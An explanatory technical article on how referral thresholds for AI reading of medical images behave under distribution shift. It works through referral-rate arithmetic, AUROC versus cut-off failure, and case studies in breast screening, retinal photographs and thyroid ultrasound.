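# Setting referral thresholds for automated medical image reading when the data change

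## How a threshold becomes a referral rate

Automated medical image reading uses software to judge, from a photograph, an X-ray or a scan, whether a patient shows signs of a disease. Most of this software is a neural network that has learned from thousands of images with known diagnoses. It gives each new image a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning stronger signs of disease. Someone must then choose a cut-off, called the threshold, and decide what happens to images on each side of it. One common action is referral (some authors write "deferral"), which means sending the image to a human reader instead of letting the software decide alone. The share of all images sent to a human is the referral rate, and the share the software decides by itself is its coverage.

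The threshold therefore determines how much reading is left for people and how many mistakes go uncaught. An operating point is a threshold together with the error rates and referral rate it produces on a given population. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) write in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that developers usually fix the threshold in advance, ideally in a large validation study, and sometimes adjust it on historical data from the hospital that will use it. This works as long as new patients and images resemble the old ones.

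Health services already rely on such thresholds. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) lists clinics in the United States and Hungary and the screening programme of the Danish Capital Region as users of AI in breast screening. In November 2026 England launched a trial due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

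### Three workflows and their workloads

The same score can serve quite different arrangements, and the number that stands for human workload differs between them.

In uncertainty referral, the software makes a yes-or-no decision on every image, and a separate uncertainty score measures how doubtful that decision is. The simplest score uses the probability the model gives to its own answer, so 0.97 is confident and 0.55 is doubtful. Doubtful images go to a doctor, so the human workload is the referral rate. Konuk, Welch and colleagues studied this arrangement in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 20 centres in eight countries.

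Sign-off uses the disease score directly. Images with scores below the threshold receive a normal report that no human has checked. Radiologists read the rest, so their workload is the share of images at or above the threshold. The only error that can go unseen is a normal report for a diseased patient. Oxipit, which sells such software for chest X-rays, says in *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* that its product leaves the report to the hospital radiologist at the slightest suspicion of an abnormality, and that in primary care up to 80% of a day's chest X-rays may show none.

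Most organised European breast screening programmes use double reading, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of the Norwegian programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and an extra human review, called arbitration or consensus, settles cases where they disagree or where at least one of them flags the woman for recall. If software replaces one reader, its threshold determines how often it flags women, and so how often it disagrees with the remaining radiologist. If the radiologist flags a share h of women, the software flags a share s, and a share b gets both flags, they disagree on h + s − 2b of all cases. A service that arbitrates every case with at least one flag has to review h + s − b.

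When software replaces one of the two readers in double reading, people still read every mammogram once and arbitrate disagreements. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing one reader with Google's mammography software, using past screens from five UK services. Ordinary reads fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943. The reduction was less than half partly because the software could not process every case. Arbitration reads rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408, and total reading time fell by only 32.1%. The published totals are consistent with counting each arbitration read as five ordinary reads, which is why a relatively small number of disputed cases offset so much of the time saved.

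Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Machine-learning papers often call sensitivity "recall". But in breast screening, the recall rate is the share of women whom a reader, human or software, would call back for further tests. Error recall is the share of the software's errors, whether false positives or false negatives, that go to a human.

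"Referral" is ambiguous too, because it can mean sending an image to a human reader or a patient to a specialist. Eye clinics call diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) "referable" when it is severe enough for a specialist to see the patient. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) uses both senses: the model screens for referable disease, and "selective referral" sends its most uncertain images to a human. A photograph of plainly severe disease is referable, but the software may classify it with too little uncertainty to send it to a human.

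### The arithmetic of uncertainty referral

Suppose the software is wrong on a share e of all images. "Wrong" means that it disagrees with the reference standard, the outcome or expert judgement that counts as the true answer. Let R be the error recall, and let F be the share of *correct* decisions that the threshold sends to a human anyway. Referred images are either caught errors or needless referrals, so

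referral rate = eR + (1 − e)F

The errors that escape make up e(1 − R) of all images. This is the marginal unsafe rate: wrong automated decisions as a share of every case, including the referred ones. Dividing it by coverage gives the selective risk, the error rate among the cases that the software decides alone:

selective risk = e(1 − R) / (1 − referral rate)

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines both quantities and calls the marginal unsafe rate "generalized risk". Selective risk applies to a patient whose image the software has already accepted, while the marginal unsafe rate applies to any patient who comes in for imaging. Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove the selective-risk formula in *Auditing the Judge*, a study of language models that check answers to mathematics problems. The formula relies only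 on counting, so it also holds for X-rays.

For example, software might err on 10% of images and, at a given threshold, refer 95% of its errors and needlessly refer 20% of its correct decisions. If the hospital then buys new scanners and keeps the same threshold, the error rate might rise to 20%, while the share of errors referred falls to 80% and the share of correct decisions referred rises to 35%.

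| Per 1,000 images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions referred | 95 | 160 |
| Correct decisions referred | 180 | 280 |
| All referrals | 275 (27.5%) | 440 (44%) |
| Decided automatically | 725 | 560 |
| Wrong among those decided automatically | 5 | 40 |
| Selective risk | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Marginal unsafe rate | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Human workload grows by 60% and the number of errors that no human reviews grows eightfold, although the software has not changed. Changing one number at a time shows the effect of each. If only the error rate doubled, the referral rate would rise to 35% and selective risk to 1.5%. If error recall then fell to 80% as well, selective risk would rise to 5.9%, but the referral rate would fall to 32%, because errors that the uncertainty score misses are not referred. The rise in F adds the last 12 percentage points of referrals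 and catches no further errors.

So a stable or falling workload is weak evidence of safety. A department can see its referral rate by the end of the first day, but the error recall may take years to establish, because images in clinical use typically arrive without a true answer attached (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025, *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*). Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to learn who had cancer.

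The formula also counts errors that reach a human, but humans make mistakes too. Konuk and colleagues therefore add the doctors' errors on referred images to the software's errors on the rest. In their ovarian data, referring more images lowered the combined error rate up to a point, then raised it, because doctors were more accurate than the software only where the software was unsure. The combined system needed more human reading to perform well on images from hospitals and ultrasound machines absent from the training data. The formula assigns no weight to an error or to a human read, which the later section on learned referral in breast and tuberculosis screening covers.

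### The arithmetic of a disease score

For sign-off and for a software reader in breast screening, the threshold sits on the disease score, and the matching quantity is the share of images that the software flags:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Prevalence is the share of the population that has the disease. The first product is the share of the population that is diseased and flagged by the software, and the second is the share that is healthy but flagged by mistake.

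The formula reproduces the recall rates reported by Kelly and colleagues. Their data included 2,001 cancers among 115,973 women, a prevalence of 1.7%. At its chosen threshold, the software had a sensitivity of 54.1% (low because the reference standard included cancers that surfaced only later) and a specificity of 94.3%. The formula therefore gives 0.9% of women flagged with cancer and 5.6% flagged without it, for a total recall rate of 6.5%. For the first human reader, with a sensitivity of 43.7% and a specificity of 95.2%, it gives 5.5%. The software's sensitivity was over ten points higher and its specificity less than one point lower, but the lower specificity accounts for about five-sixths of the extra recalls.

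At low prevalence, the referral workload depends mainly on specificity, because the share of people who are both diseased and flagged can never exceed the prevalence. If one person in a hundred has the disease, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% adds 0.2 percentage points to the flagged share, whereas lowering specificity from 95% to 90% adds almost five. Staff planning therefore depends on how well the software clears healthy people.

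Safety figures also look better when disease is rare. In a sign-off workflow, the selective risk is the missed disease, prevalence × (1 − sensitivity), divided by the share of images signed off. At a prevalence of 1%, a program that signed off images at random would have a selective risk of only 1%, so a vendor's claim that 99% of automated normal reports are correct would not show that the program does better than chance. The share of diseased patients who received a normal report is more informative.

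### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to set the threshold and the data the software is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts such differences into five types by what has changed between the patient's anatomy, the image and the label. The types that matter most for what follows are changes in image appearance, disease frequency and labelling practice.

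Castro and colleagues use the term acquisition shift for changes in scanner, resolution or protocol that make the same anatomy look different in an image. When Roschewitz and colleagues simulated a manufacturer's update that made mammograms sharper, the balance between sensitivity and specificity at the existing threshold changed suddenly and substantially. The maker of the reading software may have no say in whether hospitals get such updates.

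When disease becomes more or less common, the mix of diseased and healthy images changes, but the appearance of each kind does not. Flühmann and colleagues drew test sets of chest X-rays in which between 5% and 95% of patients had pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), against 38% in the original collection. Sensitivity and specificity stayed constant, while accuracy and the share of flagged cases with real disease changed. The workload changes too. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the software would flag 40% of images at the original prevalence and 14% at a prevalence of 5%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that tuned decision rules may no longer work well after such a change. The cut-off keeps its sensitivity and specificity, but the balance of missed disease against false alarms that made it a sensible choice has changed.

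Labelling practice changes when the same image would receive a different label. Castro and colleagues give the example of hospitals that use slightly different grading scales, or that have senior radiologists labelling in one place and trainees in another. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on American chest X-rays with labels text-mined from radiology reports, then tested them on X-rays from Hanoi that five radiologists had labelled by consensus. The networks ranked patients better in Hanoi, and the researchers thought this was consistent with cleaner labels. A change in labelling alone does not affect scores or referrals, only how many decisions count as errors.

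In practice, these kinds of change can occur together, and they are hard to tell apart from the scores alone because a new scanner can raise scores much as an increase in disease would. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues stress in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that they need different remedies. Correcting for disease frequency when the real change was in the scanner can make matters much worse.

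### Why a good ranking does not protect a cut-off

Developers most often summarise performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and depends only on the order of the scores. A threshold is a fixed point on the score scale, so if every score rises by the same amount, the referral rate can change while AUROC stays the same.

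Suppose all diseased images score between 0.6 and 0.9, all healthy ones between 0.1 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. A new scanner produces paler images, and every score halves. Diseased images now score between 0.3 and 0.45. They still score above every healthy image, so the AUROC remains 1, but they all fall below the threshold, so sensitivity drops from 100% to zero.

Real cases come close to this. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one of their networks to X-rays from Stanford, its sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8% for edema (fluid in the lungs) and from 40.9% to 13.6% for an enlarged heart, though the AUROC for both findings stayed above 0.82. The direction of the change was not predictable either. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), the other network's sensitivity rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a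 milder example from 5,992 cases at 13 Thai hospitals. Mean AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.970, but sensitivity for atelectasis at the old threshold was 66.9%, despite an AUROC of 0.983.

The best evidence that a misplaced cut-off can cause poor performance comes from correcting it without changing the model. Roschewitz and colleagues mapped the scores from an unfamiliar mammography scanner onto the distribution of scores from the original one, which shifts and stretches the scale but keeps the images in the same order. On one of three unfamiliar scanners, this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect) from 0.295 to 0.651.

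A shift of this kind can also occur between patient groups within one hospital. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) compares patient groups at a single institution. Across 117 chest X-ray models, racial groups differed significantly in the share of healthy patients flagged at the common threshold, while AUROC did not differ significantly in any model. A single hospital-wide referral rate can therefore hide quite different rates for different patient groups.

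AUROC can hide differences between uncertainty scores at the referral rate a department uses. Gulati and Wunder prove that, at a given error rate, the AUROC for separating right from wrong decisions is tied to error recall averaged over every referral rate from 0 to 100%. That average gives no extra weight to the 5% rate, even if a department can review only 5% of its images. In one of their experiments, the AUROC comparison did not establish a difference between two scores, but at 5% review one of them caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

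### What to hold constant

*AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) describes two standard ways to state the goal. One is to cap the selective risk and automate as much as possible, and the other is to fix the coverage and minimize the selective risk. On a single dataset the choice hardly matters, because each threshold gives one pair of risk and coverage values, so either formulation can lead to the same threshold. When the data change, these pairs change too. Because a service has only one threshold to adjust, it can then keep only one of the threshold, the error recall and the referral rate at its old value, barring coincidence.

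Keeping the threshold is the default, and it is the easiest policy to document and approve. However, the workload and the error recall then change with the data. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of chest X-ray models for tuberculosis screening, set thresholds for 95% sensitivity on one dataset and applied them to others. Only four of sixteen such transfers kept the 95% sensitivity, and some of those four were useless. One model kept its sensitivity but flagged nearly everyone, with specificities of about 4% and 3%.

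Keeping the error recall means moving the threshold until it again catches, say, 95% of errors. This requires enough images with known true answers from the new setting to include a fair number of errors. In the worked example, raising error recall from 80% back to 95% after the shift means referring more images. F would then be at least 35%, so the referral rate would be at least 47%, and probably well above it. Catching the last few errors tends to require the most extra referrals. *SCOUT* (2026), a system that finds tissue in digital pathology slides, has a review flag whose threshold its developers fixed before testing. At one setting, it flagged 31.4% of test slides and caught 61.9% of the slide groups that contained a failure. A stricter setting caught 95.2% of those groups but flagged 71.2% of the slides. Its thresholds come from a procedure with a statistical guarantee, which the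 section on multi-disease retinal screening explains.

To keep the referral rate at 20%, a department ranks incoming images by uncertainty and refers the top 20%, whatever their scores. This needs no true answers, and it suits a department with a fixed number of readers. The referral rate stays at 20% even if a scanner that produces paler images halves every disease score, but the choice of images and the number of errors can change. A diseased image that scored 0.9, a confident answer, now scores 0.45 and looks very doubtful. Another diseased image that scored 0.6 now scores 0.3 and looks less doubtful than before, although the software now wrongly calls it healthy.

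In Mardhani's study of retinal photographs, a model that referred 20% of images from the collection used in training missed no referable disease among the 293 photographs it decided alone. At the same referral rate on a second collection, it missed 519 cases among roughly 1,500 automated decisions. The published counts imply that its overall error rate rose from 9% to 40%. They also imply that its error recall, the share of errors caught by referral, fell from 58% to 23%, when referring one image in five at random would have caught 20%.

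## Retinal photographs: referral curves on benchmarks and on new populations

At a referral rate of 20%, Mardhani's retinal software did well on one collection of photographs and badly on another. A referral curve shows the result at every rate a clinic could choose. To draw one, researchers take a test set with known answers and sort the images by the software's uncertainty about each. They remove the most uncertain 1%, as if sending them to a human reader, and measure the software's performance on the other 99%. They repeat this for 2%, 3% and so on, and plot performance against the referral rate.

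If the measure is accuracy, the height of the curve is one minus the selective risk. An uncertainty score unrelated to errors gives a flat line, because removing images at random leaves the error rate unchanged. A useful score gives a rising line. If the line falls, errors are more common among images with low uncertainty scores, so referring the most uncertain images raises the error rate among the rest.

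Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) plotted referral curves for diabetic retinopathy in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained their networks on 35,126 photographs from a Kaggle competition and tested them on another 53,576. They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network on the same photograph many times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and takes the spread of the resulting scores as the uncertainty. When the task was to detect any retinopathy, referring the most uncertain 20% of photographs raised accuracy from about 87% on all photographs to at least 90% on the rest.

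The curve also rose on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, where AUROC for moderate or worse disease went from 0.955 with no referral to 0.978 with 30% referred. But Messidor was an easy test, since the networks did better on it than on the Kaggle photographs. Leibig and colleagues also tested the networks on ordinary colour photographs that were not of retinas. Uncertainty did not separate these cleanly from the Kaggle retinas, so it was not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar images.

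### The 2021 benchmark

In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), Filos, Farquhar and colleagues trained models on the Kaggle photographs, which came from the American screening provider EyePACS. They made the test harder by using APTOS, a collection from India with different cameras and patients. Band, Rudner and colleagues extended this work in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2021), a benchmark with more methods and a second kind of shift.

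Their pipeline measures uncertainty by entropy. If p is the predicted probability of referable disease, then

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Images with an entropy at or above a threshold go to a human, and the rest receive an automated diagnosis. Band and colleagues compared an ordinary network with several Bayesian methods, which treat the network's parameters as uncertain and average the predictions of several versions of the network. These methods include Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for each parameter instead of a single value.

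For the first shift, networks trained on eyes with at most moderate retinopathy were tested on 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative disease, the two worst grades. Every eye in this test set is diseased, so accuracy equals sensitivity. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy rose from 86.4% with no referral to 99.5% with half the photographs referred. The ordinary network's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 93.2%, and the weakest method's from only 52.0% to 59.3%. Where a curve rises steadily, as most did here, a clinic can use it to find the lowest referral rate that reaches a target accuracy, or the accuracy at the highest referral rate its readers can handle.

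The second shift was from the United States to India. The networks were trained on American photographs, some of which had wrong labels (covered in the section on diabetic retinopathy grading), and the shifted test set was 2,929 Indian photographs. About 41% of the Indian photographs showed referable disease, compared with 19% of the American test set. The table gives accuracy on the photographs left to the software, with AUROC in brackets.

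| Method and test set | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, US | 88.6% (0.874) | 95.9% (0.911) | 96.5% (0.949) |
| Ordinary network, India | 86.2% (0.922) | 87.6% (0.801) | 85.4% (0.554) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, US | 90.9% (0.914) | 97.4% (0.953) | 98.1% (0.974) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, India | 86.8% (0.940) | 88.1% (0.874) | 88.2% (0.653) |
| Mean-field variational inference, US | 85.7% (0.833) | 94.5% (0.855) | 95.9% (0.882) |
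| Mean-field variational inference, India | 84.1% (0.914) | 92.1% (0.938) | 92.7% (0.930) |

These accuracies imply an error recall for each row. With Monte Carlo dropout and half the photographs referred, human readers would receive about 86% of the software's errors in the American data but only 55% in the Indian data. Referring half the photographs at random would catch 50%. The drop in AUROC overstates the damage for a clinic, because accuracy stayed roughly flat. Referral was nearly useless on the Indian photographs, but not very harmful.

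The usual checks would not have revealed this, because before any referral every method had a higher AUROC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Choosing a method by its results on the American photographs would also have led to the wrong choice. Monte Carlo dropout did best on those photographs. Mean-field variational inference was among the worst there, but it had the best referral curve of any single network on the Indian photographs.

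Band and colleagues fixed the referral rate and let the threshold vary. If the threshold were fixed instead, the workload could rise or fall. In an extended version of the paper, Band and colleagues (2022) tested whether entropy could be used to distinguish Indian photographs from American ones. For Monte Carlo dropout the AUROC was 0.376, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the Indian photographs tended to have lower uncertainty. With a threshold fixed on American data, fewer of them would therefore probably have been referred to a human, even though the error rate had risen from 9.1% to 13.2%.

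The opposite happened in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), which covers several eye diseases. The threshold was set for 95% accuracy among automated decisions. On internal test data, the software referred 12% of images and was 94.7% accurate on the rest. With the same threshold, it referred 33% of a second collection and 41% of a third, which would have given readers about three times the work, but its accuracy on the remaining images was only 85.0% and 66.5%.

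### Why the curves fell

Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, looked for the cause. They studied the same shift from EyePACS to APTOS and another between two American chest X-ray collections, from CheXpert to ChestX-ray14. Besides image appearance, the X-ray collections differed in the software used to extract labels from radiology reports and in the share of positive cases, which fell from 46–59% to 2–12%, depending on the finding.

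On the Indian photographs, the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.94 with no referral, 0.91 with half the images referred and 0.82 with 70% referred. A network with additional training on unlabelled retinal photographs, including Indian ones, started at 0.95 but averaged only 0.82 over the curve. Monte Carlo dropout did not prevent the fall either. On the X-rays, the curves did not rise steadily for three of five findings. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), performance declined for most methods once the referral rate passed about 25%.

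Confident false positives caused the problem on the retinal photographs. When the software missed disease, its confidence was usually low, so referral caught many of those errors. But it gave some healthy eyes of Indian patients very high disease scores, and it was more confident in some of these false positives than in any of its correct answers about healthy eyes. As the referral rate rose, the correctly cleared healthy eyes went to human readers first, while the false positives remained with the software. AUROC fell so far because many of the healthy eyes left to the software had scores as high as those of diseased eyes.

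The logit is the network's output before it is converted to a probability. It is negative for eyes the software classifies as healthy and positive for those it classifies as diseased. Entropy depends only on the logit's distance from zero, so setting any entropy threshold means referring the images whose logits lie between −L and L, for some L.

Suppose 100 healthy eyes have logits spread evenly from −3 to −1, and 100 diseased eyes from 1 to 3. The software classifies an eye as diseased if its logit is above 0. A new camera then adds 2.5 to every logit. The healthy eyes now run from −0.5 to 1.5, and the software wrongly classifies 75 of them as diseased. Referring everything between −0.5 and 0.5 sends 50 eyes to a human, half of which the software had classified correctly, and leaves 50 false positives. Raising the cut-off to 2.5 removes all 75 errors without referring anyone.

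### Ranking failure and cut-off failure

In this example, the disease score still ranks every diseased eye above every healthy one, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. This is a cut-off failure, and moving the cut-off fixes it. In a ranking failure, the order itself is wrong, and no threshold can correct it. If an uncertainty score ranks wrong decisions as more certain than right ones, a stricter threshold refers more images but adds the confident errors last.

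A score can rank disease well but rank errors badly, which is roughly what happened with the Indian photographs. One remedy that Srivastava and colleagues tested, split referral, makes use of this. It ranks the images called healthy and the images called diseased separately, then refers the same fraction of each group. This amounts to setting two cut-offs on the disease score, one on each side of the decision boundary, instead of one symmetrical band. Setting them requires a batch of images from the new population, but the images don't need to be labelled.

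They also proved when split referral works. Let K₀ and K₁ be the shares of images that the software calls healthy and diseased, and let P₀ and P₁ be the shares of those calls that are correct among the images it keeps. Since referral takes the same fraction from both groups, their proportions stay fixed, and

accuracy on the remaining images = K₀P₀ + K₁P₁

If a higher disease score always means a higher chance of disease, removing the lowest scores among the "diseased" calls raises P₁, and removing the highest scores among the "healthy" calls raises P₀. Accuracy must then rise with the referral rate, even if the probabilities are far off. The proof no longer holds if the relation between score and disease reverses somewhere, for example when a camera artefact produces the highest scores. Srivastava and colleagues left such cases for later work.

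The other successful remedy, domain-adversarial training, changes the network. The network learns to diagnose the labelled American photographs while learning features that do not distinguish American photographs from Indian ones. The table gives averages over the whole referral curve on the new data. For X-rays it uses balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

| Method | Retina, AUROC | Retina, accuracy | X-ray, AUROC | X-ray, balanced accuracy |
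|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.868 | 91.7% | 0.836 | 75.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.870 | 93.0% | 0.827 | 73.5% |
| Split referral | 0.964 | 94.4% | 0.880 | 84.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.979 | 96.0% | 0.882 | 84.6% |

Before any referral, the adversarially trained network classified 88.7% of the Indian photographs correctly, and the standard one 87.8%. The gain from adversarial training therefore came mostly from ordering doubtful cases better. On the original population, however, adversarial training lowered the average AUROC over the curve from 0.930 to 0.900. Split referral takes less work to try because it doesn't change the network.

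A small set of labelled local images can also help. When Band and colleagues chose their training settings partly by performance on Indian validation photographs, without training on them, the accuracy curves on the Indian test set became higher and steeper.

Rescaling probabilities has much less effect on referral. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant so that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies more closely. With two classes, this cannot change how images rank by uncertainty, so the referral curve stays the same. On a 100-class benchmark of everyday images, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but did not bring selective performance closer to the ideal.

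In *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) set a disease threshold on APTOS and applied it to 1,744 photographs from Messidor-2. Sensitivity for referable disease fell from 94.6% to 41.5%, while specificity rose from 92.5% to 98.5%. AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.861, so the score ranked patients less accurately than on APTOS, though still fairly well. A new cut-off could therefore recover sensitivity on Messidor-2, but it could not bring both sensitivity and specificity back to their APTOS levels.

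A much lower threshold, also chosen on APTOS, raised sensitivity on Messidor-2 to 67.9% and lowered specificity to 87.2%. The software would flag 27% of photographs instead of 12%, according to the formula for the flagged share. The lower threshold recovered about half of the lost sensitivity, but these figures are averages of three training runs whose results varied widely. With an AUROC of 0.861, no threshold can restore both the original sensitivity and specificity.

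### Uncertainty methods on APTOS and DDR

Mardhani's July 2026 study contains a clear ranking failure. It uses RETFound, a large network that learned general features of the retina from unlabelled photographs and turns each photograph into 1,024 numbers. The study keeps RETFound fixed and trains only a small last layer to recognise referable retinopathy, so it can compare several kinds of last layer with little computation.

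The ordinary softmax layer gives a single probability. The variational Bayesian layer learns a distribution for each of its weights, and the Laplace layer adds an estimate of uncertainty after ordinary training. The fifth method in the table, SNGP, is designed to give less certain predictions for images unlike those in its training data. Only the SNGP layer was trained on APTOS and then tested on DDR, a larger retinopathy collection, without retraining. The other two layers tested on DDR were trained on DDR. The APTOS test covered 366 photographs and the DDR test 1,878.

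| Last layer | Training data | Test data | Missed cases | False positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | APTOS | APTOS | 17 | 27 | 0.958 |
| Softmax, temperature scaling | APTOS | APTOS | 17 | 27 | 0.958 |
| Variational Bayesian | APTOS | APTOS | 6 | 33 | 0.961 |
| Laplace | APTOS | APTOS | 8 | 30 | 0.959 |
| SNGP | APTOS | APTOS | 3 | 30 | 0.971 |
| Softmax | DDR | DDR | 188 | 199 | 0.869 |
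| Variational Bayesian | DDR | DDR | 129 | 307 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | APTOS | DDR | 616 | 137 | 0.583 |

SNGP looked like the best choice on APTOS, but on DDR it missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes, and its AUROC was not far above chance. Changing the disease threshold did not solve the problem. The threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity still missed 585 diseased eyes, and one low enough to miss only 10 flagged 1,018 of the 1,034 healthy eyes.

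Its uncertainty scores failed too. Ranking by entropy left the 519 missed cases mentioned earlier after 20% referral. Ranking by the variance of its predictions left 478, but also more false positives, and caught about 19% of all errors, slightly less than random selection would. The Bayesian layer trained on DDR did better. Referral at the same rate cut its missed cases from 129 to 72 and its false positives from 307 to 194, which means it caught 39% of all errors.

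This is weak evidence against SNGP as a method. The study did not test the other APTOS-trained layers on DDR, so they might have failed as badly. The results of the layers trained on DDR show that it is also a harder dataset. Mardhani limits the conclusion to this implementation.

### Comparing referral with a lower disease threshold

In the table, the Bayesian, Laplace and SNGP rows for APTOS show versions that Mardhani selected for high sensitivity. The versions selected for the best overall fit missed 18, 21 and 18 cases respectively, while ordinary softmax missed 17. Much of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from choosing a more sensitive operating point, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate.

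Mardhani tested this by lowering the disease threshold. On APTOS, the SNGP layer missed no cases of disease at a threshold of 0.20, but it flagged 67 of the 212 healthy eyes. Keeping the usual threshold and referring the 73 most uncertain photographs also left no missed cases among the automated decisions, and the published rates imply only 14 false positives among those decisions.

Both methods send about the same number of eyes for human attention. The lower threshold flags 221 eyes, all 154 diseased ones and 67 false positives. With uncertainty referral, the software flags 143 and sends another 73 to a reader, a total of 216. But a reader can recognize healthy eyes from their photographs, without a specialist appointment. If the readers made no mistakes, 168 eyes would need a specialist's attention instead of 221. Whether that justifies 73 extra readings depends on what a reading and an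 appointment cost, which the section on learned referral covers.

On DDR, lowering the softmax layer's threshold to 0.03 eliminated missed cases, but the software flagged 1,772 of 1,878 eyes, including 928 healthy ones. The Bayesian layer with 20% referral needed about 375 human readings and produced 194 false positives, but it missed 72 cases. These figures do not show which approach is better, because the number of missed cases differs. A fair test would lower the softmax threshold only until it also missed 72 cases, then compare false positives and human readings.

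## Thyroid ultrasound: a frozen referral policy on a second dataset

The retinal studies mostly compared uncertainty scores across a range of referral rates, but a hospital has to fix its thresholds before new patients arrive. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested fixed thresholds on ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, lumps in the thyroid gland that are usually harmless. They set every threshold on one dataset, TN5000, and applied it unchanged to another, TN3K. They posted the study in July 2026 and revised it in November.

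The first collection, *TN5000* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), contains 5,000 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. *Development of Hybrid Deep Learning Systems Combining Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ucuzal, Colak and Guldogan, 2026) reports that all of them come from one Chinese cancer hospital and two models of scanner, and that 3,574 (71%) show malignant nodules. By comparison, only about 5–15% of nodules seen in routine practice are malignant. The second collection, TN3K, contains images from various devices. Sadib and colleagues used 614 of them, of which 236 (38%) showed malignant nodules.

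### Two gates

The software consists of five networks that learned from the same images but started from different random settings. Each network gives its own probability that a nodule is malignant. The first gate measures how much the five disagree, using a quantity called mutual information:

mutual information = H(average of the five probabilities) − average of the five H values

H is the entropy defined in the previous section. If all five networks give a probability of 0.5, the mutual information is zero, even though the prediction is as uncertain as possible. If three networks give 0.9 and two give 0.1, the mutual information is about 0.36. Images with mutual information above a threshold go to a radiologist.

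The second gate sorts the remaining images by their average probability. The software recommends a fine-needle biopsy, in which a doctor draws cells from the nodule, if the average is at or above an upper cut-off. It suggests no biopsy if the average is below a lower cut-off. Images with averages in between go to a radiologist, including the image to which all five networks assign 0.5. Neither gate catches an image that all five networks classify wrongly with high confidence.

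Sadib and colleagues set the thresholds on labelled images that had not been used to train the networks. They tried letting 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of these images through the first gate. Among the images that passed, they looked for the highest setting of the lower cut-off that kept the negative predictive value (the share of no-biopsy suggestions that were correct) at 98% or more. They also looked for the lowest setting of the upper cut-off that kept the positive predictive value (the share of biopsy recommendations that concerned malignant nodules) at 95% or more.

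The "80% policy" below is the one whose first gate let through 80% of the images used to set the thresholds. Its coverage is below 80% because the second gate refers additional images.

### Results on TN5000

For the internal test, the researchers divided TN5000 into five parts, or folds. Each fold served once as the test set, and they used the other four to train new networks and set new thresholds. Under the 80% policy, 31.1% of images went to a radiologist, 60.0% received a biopsy recommendation and 8.9% a no-biopsy suggestion. Of the 3,574 malignant images, 14 received a no-biopsy suggestion and 708 went to a radiologist.

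These counts give a positive predictive value of 95.1%, just above the target. The negative predictive value was 96.8%, below the 98% target, because 14 of the 443 images that the software cleared were malignant. Such a shortfall is to be expected, because searching for the highest cut-off that meets a target favours cut-offs that happened to do well on the images used in the search. Those cut-offs are likely to do a little worse on new images.

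Even these results may be somewhat optimistic. TN5000 has no patient identifiers, so Sadib and colleagues could not ensure that each patient's images were all in either the training set or the test set. Zhang and colleagues had kept only one image per patient from each viewing angle, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.
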